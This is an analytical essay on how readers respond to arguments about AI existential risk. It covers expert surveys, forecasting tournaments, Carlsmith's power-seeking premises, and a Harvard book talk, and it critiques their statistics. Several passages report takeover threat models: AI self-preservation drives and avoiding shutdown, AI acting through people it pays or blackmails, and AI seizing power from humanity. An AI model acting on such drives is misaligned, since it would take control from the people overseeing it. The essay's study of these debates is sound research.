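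People sometimes leave a survey because they disapprove of it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

People who left Field's survey because of the excerpt they were shown bias the comparison between excerpts, while those who left before seeing one only make the sample less representative. Suppose 28 people receive an excerpt, six of them dislike it so much that they close the survey, and the other 22 rate it 3 on average. If the six would have rated it 1, the average for all 28 would have been about 2.6, so the survey overstates the excerpt's rating by about 0.4 points. If an excerpt merely bored people and lost six readers of average opinion, its rating would not be inflated.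 Field could check for this bias by seeing whether the people who left after a particular excerpt had been unusually sceptical in their earlier answers.

Participants also read for only five minutes, enough for about 1,250 words at 250 words a minute. Axios put *Situational Awareness* at 50,000 words, so they saw at most 2 or 3 percent of it. The pilot's raters and Gates's interviewees had spent far longer on the arguments. Five minutes is still a realistic amount of time for a researcher to give an unsolicited link, and outreach workers have reason to expect little from one. But the survey can't show what effect the full texts would have. Field also asked for the second round of answers straight after the reading, so he would have missed anyone who changed their mind a week later or changed it back.

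### Familiarity and concern

For his other main finding, which did not depend on the reading, Field asked participants how well they knew various terms, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well", and compared the answers with their beliefs. The terms included "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, and "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the instrumental incentives that Gates had put to interviewees, such as a system's reason to avoid being shut down.

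Field mistakenly wrote in the abstract that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21 percent is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Field counts 63 percent as unfamiliar with it, which leaves 37 percent who knew at least something about it. Many participants accepted the idea without knowing its name, since 51 percent agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

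Of the participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Participants who knew instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29 percent compared with 41 percent). The next table gives the correlations between familiarity with three terms and agreement with five of the statements.

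| Term | 4: Tools without goals | 5: Risks overstated | 6: Can turn AIs off | 7: Self-preservation drives | 9: Researchers should be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

These correlations are modest, although Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. Even if all 111 participants answered both questions, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.05 and −0.40. Familiarity with the term "AI alignment" is barely related to any of the beliefs. Familiarity with any of the three terms is only weakly related to answers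 to statement 9, the most direct question about whether researchers should worry.

Field infers from these correlations that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with its premises. He recommends that communication about AI safety begin by explaining the basic concepts. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and would learn the terms even if the reading never changed their views.

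The safety researchers in the sample could also produce the correlation by themselves. Imagine 20 safety researchers, 90 percent of whom know the term "instrumental convergence", and 80 other experts, 15 percent of whom do. The safety researchers' answers to the statement that risks are overstated average 2, and the others' average 3. Within each group, knowing the term makes no difference to the answers. But in the combined sample, the people who know the term average 2.4 and the rest nearly 3, which gives a correlation of about −0.22 if the answers have a standard deviation of 1.2. Field found almost exactly this correlation for the statement. The numbers in this example are invented, but any sample that includes AI safety researchers will tend to show this pattern. Recalculating the correlation without them would be a simple check.

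In Field's data, however, participants who knew more about Markov fields, a technical concept in statistics and ML, agreed more often that AGI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Applying Field's reasoning about instrumental convergence to this result would lead to the conclusion that worried people need to learn more statistics. Few people in AI safety would accept that, and Field's original argument is equally weak.

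Other surveys have found that researchers who think more about the subject are more concerned. In *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, those who had thought more about the social effects of human-level AI rated existential risk higher and were more in favour of prioritising safety research. This is also only a correlation, and researchers who were already worried may have thought about the subject more as a result.

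The interviews are some evidence against Field's explanation. More than half of the researchers who answered called the instrumental argument invalid at some point, even though Gates had just explained it to them in plain words.

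## Panels paid to read and argue about AI risk for weeks

Field's participants read for under five minutes and barely changed their answers. More time and money might have moved them further. Three panels in 2022 and 2023 required much more effort, but all three relied heavily on generalist forecasters, so they are only indirect evidence about ML researchers.

The largest panel, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had 169 members, about half of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tournament's experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but also graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. One member, Peter McCluskey, said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The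 second panel had 22 members. Nine were superforecasters, so at most 13 joined as AI specialists, and some of those were general researchers who knew a lot about AI. The third panel consisted of superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

### Four months of forecasting for prizes

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) contrasts the experts' knowledge of particular risks with the superforecasters' record of accurate short-term forecasts. Both groups went through four stages, forecasting alone at first and later in teams.

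*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* advertised pay of 2,000 to 10,000 dollars. It also offered ten prizes of 2,000 dollars for completing the sign-up survey, with better odds for people who answered its forecasting questions accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had an incentive during the tournament to write persuasive reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. An organiser can apply that rule directly to a question that resolves in two years. But participants can't wait until 2100 to be paid for forecasting whether humanity survives until then, so rewards for the long-range questions have to depend on something else, such as how well participants predict one another's answers.

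At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 percent for the experts and 2.13 percent for the superforecasters. The experts also gave higher figures than the superforecasters for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI.

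The two groups wrote over five million words of reasoning and discussion, and the institute had expected them to converge as they argued. But Avital Morris, one of its researchers, wrote that they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that had divided them most, including extinction from AI. They often agreed, though, about what would happen in the next few years. Morris concluded that at least some of the short-range questions were poor early warnings, because two people who expect the same events by 2030 can't use those events to find out which of them is right about 2100.

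Some readers thought the tournament had not given the arguments a fair chance. Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), suggested that many participants had never really encountered the case for AI extinction, and that they could not absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Another participant, Damien Laird, recalled that team members commented less as the months went on. McCluskey admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI, because he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed.

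### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute set up a smaller panel in April and May 2023 to answer these complaints. For the sceptical side it chose 11 people who had given good reasons in the tournament for putting the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned side it chose 11 people it expected to put the chance above 10 percent, mostly AI safety researchers and general researchers. It started from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

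Before the discussions began, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Between calls, the participants argued in an online forum.

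The institute asked participants to work 3 to 10 hours a week for eight weeks and paid them by the hour, up to that weekly maximum. The median concerned participant worked for 31 hours. The median sceptic worked for 80, over 20 times the reading time suggested in the pilot by Gates and Burns.

The next table gives each group's estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

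| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, nearly all because the concerned group's median fell. That median went from 250 times the sceptical one to about 170 times. The groups never overlapped. At the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2 percent, and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4 percent.

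Even this modest convergence was due in good part to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. If each of the six had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, all six would have lowered it only about 1.6 percent of the time. But OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about regulation or about how seriously people were taking the risk. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover that leaves people alive, and one gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the panel, so the discussions may explain very little of the fall.

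The case about takeover matters because *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems rule over billions of living people would not count. In a comment on the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the focus on extinction possibly misleading, and he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Some concerned participants would probably have given higher figures under a broader definition.

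### What still divided them

The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. The next table gives their median answers to several other questions. "Severe harm" means that AI causes extinction, halves the population or pushes average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
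| Such AI exists by 2100 but people don't deploy it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
| The world economy grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

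The sceptics put the chance of severe harm over the thousand years at 30 percent and the concerned group put it at 40 percent, so much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics thought that a machine able to do most mental work would still lack robots, that some important tasks would take a long time to automate, and that companies adopt new technology slowly. The concerned participants replied that an AI system could act through computers and through people it paid or blackmailed, and that it would speed up AI research.

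The two groups also disagreed about the goals AI systems would have. The sceptics pointed out that few of the goals a system might have require anyone's death. The concerned group answered with the instrumental argument that Gates had put to interviewees, and added that people would compete with such a system for the Earth's resources.

The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250, and the organisers collected forecasts on the best 33. The strongest crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world.

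Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and Yael put it at 22.9 percent. If METR found these abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22 percent and Yael to 30.5 percent, which would widen the gap. If it didn't, Yael would come down to 19.4 percent and Blake would hardly move. Both considered the second outcome more likely, so on average they could expect the gap to shrink by about one percentage point, or about 5 percent of it.

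### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and estimate the probability of each premise, whereas the tournament and its successor gave people no single argument to judge step by step. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' estimates differed most from Carlsmith's on the last three premises.

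| | Carlsmith's report | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six premises, by 2070 | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' last three figures multiply to 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent. Their estimate for all six premises should therefore be at most 0.5 percent, even if they were certain of the first three, but it was 1 percent. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because summaries of a group's answers don't multiply the way one person's answers do. Suppose three forecasters judge a two-step argument. The first gives the steps probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, the second 10 and 90, and the third 10 and 10. The median for each step is 10 percent, and those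 medians multiply to 1 percent. But the forecasters' own products are 9, 9 and 1 percent, which have a median of 9 percent.

The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith by far the most over the fifth premise, where their estimate was an eighth of his. They thought that if AI systems did enormous damage, people would very probably stop them before losing control for good. Many of Gates's interviewees similarly objected that designers or monitors would catch a dangerous system, but the superforecasters expected people to notice after a disaster as well as before it.

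The sixth premise is partly about values, and better evidence about how AI systems behave won't settle disagreements about those values. By giving the premise 40 percent, the superforecasters implied that humanity could permanently lose power without this being an existential catastrophe. Some participants in the second panel likewise said they would not necessarily mind AI displacing humans as the main force in the world.

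The superforecasters were also more concerned about a longer period. They estimated a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together, these estimates imply a 2.4 percent risk, not counting the risk from AGI that arrives after 2070.

The readers gave these estimates after reading the report, with no earlier answers for comparison, so the review can't show whether the report changed anyone's mind. A group of careful readers studied the full argument and still arrived at a fifth of Carlsmith's figure. Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards their view.

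### Why so few people moved

None of these panels varied the pay or the hours, so their results don't show what an extra week or an extra thousand dollars would achieve. They do make lack of time a much less likely explanation for the disagreement. In a survey after the second panel, each side listed the other's best arguments in roughly the words the other side had used. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the opposing group. The participants had clearly heard one another out, although some still complained that the others had misunderstood them, and summarising an argument takes fairly little understanding.

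Prior exposure is a better explanation, at least for the second panel. The institute recruited sceptics who had spent months in the tournament and ended with risk estimates below 1 percent, and concerned participants who mostly worked in the field. Someone who has already weighed an argument has no reason to change her estimate when she hears it again. The panel was therefore a hard test of persuasion, and its results are weak evidence of how an ML researcher new to the subject would respond. The tournament is more relevant because some of its participants were new to the arguments, though they also had to consider many other risks.

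A large gap also takes a lot of evidence to close. To go from 0.1 percent to 20 percent, a sceptic's odds have to rise from 1:999 to 1:4, a factor of about 250. She would need evidence 250 times more likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe than in one that isn't, and essays rarely contain evidence that strong. The median sceptic said that a positive finding from METR, the kind of evidence readers in the pilot had asked for, would raise the estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, roughly a factor of ten.

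Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. One concerned participant noticed that the sceptics asked how many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group asked how many must go right for it to survive. If catastrophe requires five events with a 30 percent chance each, given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If survival requires five safeguards that each hold with 90 percent probability, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Both sets of assumptions look moderate, and a reader who frames the problem one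 way can learn many new facts without changing that framing.

The sceptics had a simpler explanation, that the arguments for AI risk are weak. They said nobody should put much weight on theory without examples from real systems. Their estimates stayed steady, which would be expected if the arguments were weak, but also if the sceptics were stubborn, as their opponents might suspect. If the case for concern were plainly bad, 31 hours with able critics might also have shaken its supporters more, especially as they had little to say against the sceptics' point that killing everyone is hard. The results show at most that neither side had an argument strong enough to win over informed opponents.

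Reputation may also have played a part, though the evidence is thin. Concerned participants had often built careers around AI risk, and superforecasters are known for not being swayed by dramatic stories. The tournament's organisers later suggested that people look for confirming evidence when a question is so distant that they will never be embarrassed by the result. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were. In the second panel, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The concerned participants would have become much less worried if three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have moved at all. Rosenberg and colleagues thought trust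 in the peers' reasoning was a more likely explanation for this than a wish to fit in, but their data can't separate the two.

Small changes in belief may also be normal when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint projects with people who disagreed with them. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had run new studies together. The institute's participants mainly had arguments and forecasts to exchange, so they had less reason to change their minds.

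### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions, on AI and other risks, had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, so their accuracy gave little reason to trust one side's view of AI risk over the other's. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute also reported no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

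Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules such as extending a trend did well on them. Forecasters who assume that the world changes slowly will score well on such questions, even if the assumption fails later. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat extending a trend.

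Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress on at least one prominent question. The superforecasters predicted that an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters predicted and five years earlier than the experts did. Most of the second panel's questions will have answers by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right.

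## Two tests on audiences who were not machine learning researchers

Most people on the forecasting panels had already thought hard about the future, and few of them changed their minds about AI. Most members of the public have heard less about the subject, so an argument might change their views more. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a test on Americans who each read one short argument online. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk before and after the event. Average estimates of the risk rose in both studies, but several things besides the arguments could have caused this.

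### Ten arguments about risk and one about music

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young had written ten arguments for a wiki, each with two to four steps and a few counterarguments. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the "second species" argument, which is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, and that AI will in effect be a species that does both better than humans and so will dominate them. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

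About 570 people took part in four rounds, about 500 of them in the main one. Each participant estimated the risk before and after reading one text, and rated how compelling the text was. One of the organisers told a reader that the participants came from Positly, a platform that recruits people for online studies. As far as the organiser could recall, the only condition was being in America. AI Impacts did not state the pay, but participants presumably earned something, since the organiser mentioned that the recruitment source affected whether they could give people extra rewards afterwards.

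In the first round, people who changed their estimates mostly lowered them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young eventually blamed the text's counterarguments. With the counterarguments included, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it. If both directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about 1 percent of the time. After Grace and Young cut the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. This compares different rounds rather than randomly assigned groups, but the reversal is large. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, since participants had read the objections last, without any answers to them. Readers may similarly like a text such as Steinhardt's for admitting doubts but be less worried after reading it.

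In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer. AI Impacts reported that the average rose by "about 1.3%" for the ten risk arguments. It probably meant percentage points, because the answers were themselves percentages. From the survey's average of 24 percent, that would be a rise to about 25.3 percent, whereas a relative increase of 1.3 percent would reach only 24.3 percent.

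Either way, the change is small and could be due to chance. The percentages correspond to roughly 100 people moving up and 75 moving down. If each person were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time. Grace and Young called the survey "small and scrappy" and had not checked it carefully for errors.

The control text makes the result look even weaker. It was a claim about music production, which Grace and Young introduced, like the other texts, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments, and third from the top for being compelling. A reader sensibly suggested that participants may have found it a compelling argument about music.

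If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points and about 45 people read each of the eleven texts, the average for all ten risk arguments would have to exceed the control's by about three points to be statistically significant. Any two arguments would have to differ by more than four points for the difference between them to be significant. The ranking of the arguments is therefore mostly guesswork. The highest-ranked arguments were about people misusing the power AI gives them, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control. Arguments about AI systems with bad goals ranked lower.

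### Why the appeal to experts came last

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. Grace found this interesting because people constantly use the argument in public to justify concern about AI. It holds that AI researchers, forecasters and some others are best placed to judge the risk, and that the median members of these groups often give it a substantial probability.

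Readers quickly noticed that the argument's low figures were the likely cause. The version in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives 5 percent as an example of a substantial probability, and the blog version gives a range of 0.4 to 5 percent, but the median participant started at 11 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and learns that experts put it at 5 percent has good reason to lower her estimate. She may have trusted the experts completely, so the result is poor evidence that the public ignores experts.

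The same text could have the opposite effect on a superforecaster who starts at 0.4 percent, and someone who already says 5 percent would have no reason to change their estimate. One reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* proposed testing the opinions of particular experts with more extreme views, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, for comparison. That would show whether people respond to the expert or only to the number.

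### A slider, a text box or buttons

Participants gave their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range. Before reading any arguments, those who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Young suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" drew attention to low probabilities and made them seem more socially acceptable, and Grace agreed.

People who used sliders changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace's explanation was that it is hard to hit the same number twice if you don't remember it. If 100 people all think the risk is 20 percent and never change their minds, but each time are equally likely to set the slider to any whole number from 17 to 23, about 43 will appear to have become more worried, about 43 less worried, and only about 14 will give the same answer.

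This sort of noise cancels out in an average, but it can ruin a study that counts only the people who moved up. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes ten surveys of 50 American and Dutch residents each, which counted any rise in a participant's estimate of extinction risk as an effect and any fall as no change. By that rule, the arguments in AI Impacts' main round worked on 20 percent of people, although 15 percent moved the other way. The same rule would count 43 percent of the imaginary slider users as affected.

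Buttons cause a different problem, because someone has to turn each range into a number. For a range such as 5–25 percent, AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

√(5 × 25) ≈ 11.2

The 5–25 percent button was counted as its geometric mean, about 11 percent, rather than its midpoint, 15. The survey's median estimate was also 11 percent, so the median participant may have pressed this button. A participant who moves to it from the 1–5 percent button, which has a geometric mean of about 2.2, adds nine points to the total even if her real estimate rose only from 4 to 6 percent. Grace was surprised that people changed buttons about as often as they changed typed numbers, since a small change of view usually stays within one range.

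### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard to about 180 people. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spent about 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

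Before and after the event, the audience answered the same anonymous questions on their own devices. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares received 129 responses before the event and 113 after it, and could match 89 people across the two. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Kestin and Soares mention no payment.

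People chose among seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints to calculate averages. Someone whose estimate rose from 59 to 61 percent therefore counts as having moved 20 points. The median went from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which their abstract presents as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. A few people moving past 60 percent can shift the median that much, so the average is a better guide to the size of the change.

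A split of 29 to 6 is too uneven to be luck. Kestin and Soares also express this as a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares two explanations of the direction in which the 35 people moved. In the first, each had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, exactly as observed, and in the second the chance was one half:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The ratio is strong evidence that something raised the answers, but it doesn't show whether the cause was Soares's argument, a wish to be agreeable after an hour with him, or a second look at the question. To tell these apart, the organisers would have needed a control group, such as an audience at a talk about something else.

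Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and point out that anonymous answers reduce it. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the paper, and Kestin moderated the event, so neither was impartial about whether it had worked. They report the unfavourable details, including those about experts, but an independent team would have been better placed to choose the questions and the headline figures.

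The 40 people who answered only the first survey may also have been less impressed. If they had all kept their original estimates, the average rise among the 129 people who answered the first survey would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Nobody questioned the Harvard audience again. Alexander did question his blog readers again, and he reports in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* that about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. If the Harvard change faded at the same rate, a little over four of the 6.4 points would have remained by mid-April.

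### Ten self-described experts

The size of the change depended on how much people said they already knew about arguments for existential risk from AI. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about these arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
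| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The downward trend among experts comes from only two people. If each was as likely to move up as down, both would move down one time in four, so the trend is weak support for Kestin and Soares's tentative suggestion that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments.

That none of the ten experts became more worried is hardly more informative. If experts had the same 22 percent chance of becoming more worried as the people who knew a great deal, there would be about an 8 percent chance that none of the ten did (0.78¹⁰). The data are compatible with anywhere from none to about a quarter of experts becoming more worried.

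These participants' expertise was also self-reported, and it was in arguments about AI risk, not in machine learning. Some may have been ML researchers, but the survey had no question about that. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject.

The trend across the other groups is based on more people and is more believable. However, the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they had known before, which would exaggerate the differences between the groups.

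### An audience that started at 50 percent

Before Soares spoke, the median audience member chose the 40–60 percent range. Kestin and Soares had adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI authors, where the median answer was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. An audience for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unlikely to be a representative sample, and the gap gives some idea of how much it differs from AI authors.

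Self-selection is probably only part of the explanation. Kestin and Soares had told people to assume that companies would face little interference, an assumption that makes catastrophe more likely. AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023. The answer format may have contributed too. AI authors typed a number, while the Harvard audience saw seven ranges, only one of them below 5 percent. If Young was right that low buttons make low answers feel acceptable, a list of mostly higher ranges could have the opposite effect.

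A second comparison uses a question worded identically in each survey. Before the talk, 93 percent of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70 percent of 1,001 American voters in July 2023. Only four of the matched participants were undergraduates, so the people who came to the talk differed from Harvard's undergraduates in age as well as interest.

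### Applying the results to researchers

A rise of 6.4 points from near 50 percent doesn't imply a similar rise among people who start at 5 percent. Expressed as odds, the average rose from about 1.02:1 to about 1.32:1, an increase of about 29 percent. If a talk raised the odds of a researcher who starts at 5 percent by the same proportion, her estimate would rise to about 6.4 percent. This is only a rough guide because it treats an average as one person's opinion, but a study of ML researchers should be able to detect changes of a point or two.

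It is also unclear from the table whether researchers would be harder to persuade than the public. Field's experts barely changed their answers, which would fit the pattern if they resembled the most familiar groups at Harvard. But researchers can know how to train a model without knowing the arguments about AI risk. Most of Gates's interviewees had not heard of AI alignment, so many ML researchers might belong with the newcomers, the group that moved furthest.

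The measurement problems are more likely to carry over to machine learning researchers, who also forget where they set a slider. Researchers may be even more sensitive to an expert estimate quoted in a text if they know and trust the expert. An organiser could guard against both problems by having researchers type their estimates and giving some of them the quoted number without the argument.

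## How payment and self-selection shape the answers

At most 5% of the conference authors Gates invited to an interview responded. Payment might persuade some of the others to take part, but it makes the sample more typical of the profession only if it attracts people whom the topic alone would not.

### How pay can reduce or create bias

Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 ML researchers to a study of AI risk. Of the 200 who are open to the topic, 12 percent reply. Of the 800 who find it dull or silly, 3.25 percent reply. The organiser gets 24 + 26 = 50 replies, a response rate of 5 percent. Researchers open to the topic make up 20 percent of those invited but 48 percent of the sample.

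Now suppose the organiser offers a good fee. Many of the open people who had time would have replied anyway, so their rate rises only to 14 percent. The others' rate rises to 9 percent, because they now have a reason to reply. The open share falls to 28 percent of a sample of 100.

The next table adds a case in which pay doubles both groups' rates. It also gives the average rating for a text that open people score 6 and everyone else scores 4.

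| | Open people | Others | Response rate | Open share | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 researchers | 200 | 800 | | 20% | 4.40 |
| No pay | 24 | 26 | 5% | 48% | 4.96 |
| Pay mainly attracts the others | 28 | 72 | 10% | 28% | 4.56 |
| Pay doubles both rates | 48 | 52 | 10% | 48% | 4.96 |

The response rate is 10 percent in both paid cases, but pay removes most of the bias in one and none in the other. The bias depends on the ratio between the two groups' response rates, which falls from about 3.7 to 1.6 when pay mainly attracts the group less likely to reply. An organiser normally sees only the total number of replies, so she can't tell which case she is in.

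Pay can also bias a sample that would otherwise be representative. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 researchers are doctoral students, and without pay 5 percent of each group replies. The sample is then 40 percent students, the same share as in the profession. A fee matters more to students, so it raises their reply rate to 15 percent and everyone else's to only 6 percent. Students are now 60 of the 96 participants, about 63 percent. If students rate a text 5 and the rest rate it 4, the average rises from the correct 4.4 to about 4.6. Gates suspected something like this in the interviews.

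### Trials of payment

A theory from survey research fits the first example. In *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000), Groves, Singer and Corning proposed that people weigh the features of a request, such as its topic, sponsor and payment, and that the same feature matters much more to some people than to others. Payment should therefore have the largest effect on people with no other reason to take part. Groves and his colleagues found that an incentive raised participation less among people very involved in their communities, who tended to respond without one.

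In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), Groves, Presser and Dipko invited groups such as teachers and new parents to surveys on subjects that were or weren't likely to interest them. The odds of cooperating were about 40 percent higher when the subject matched the group. If open researchers in the invented example had only 40 percent higher odds of replying than the others, about 4.5 percent of them would reply without pay, and they would make up 26 percent of the sample instead of 48 percent. The example may therefore exaggerate the problem, although people probably differ more in their willingness to spend several hours reading about AI risk than in their willingness to answer a short survey about schools.

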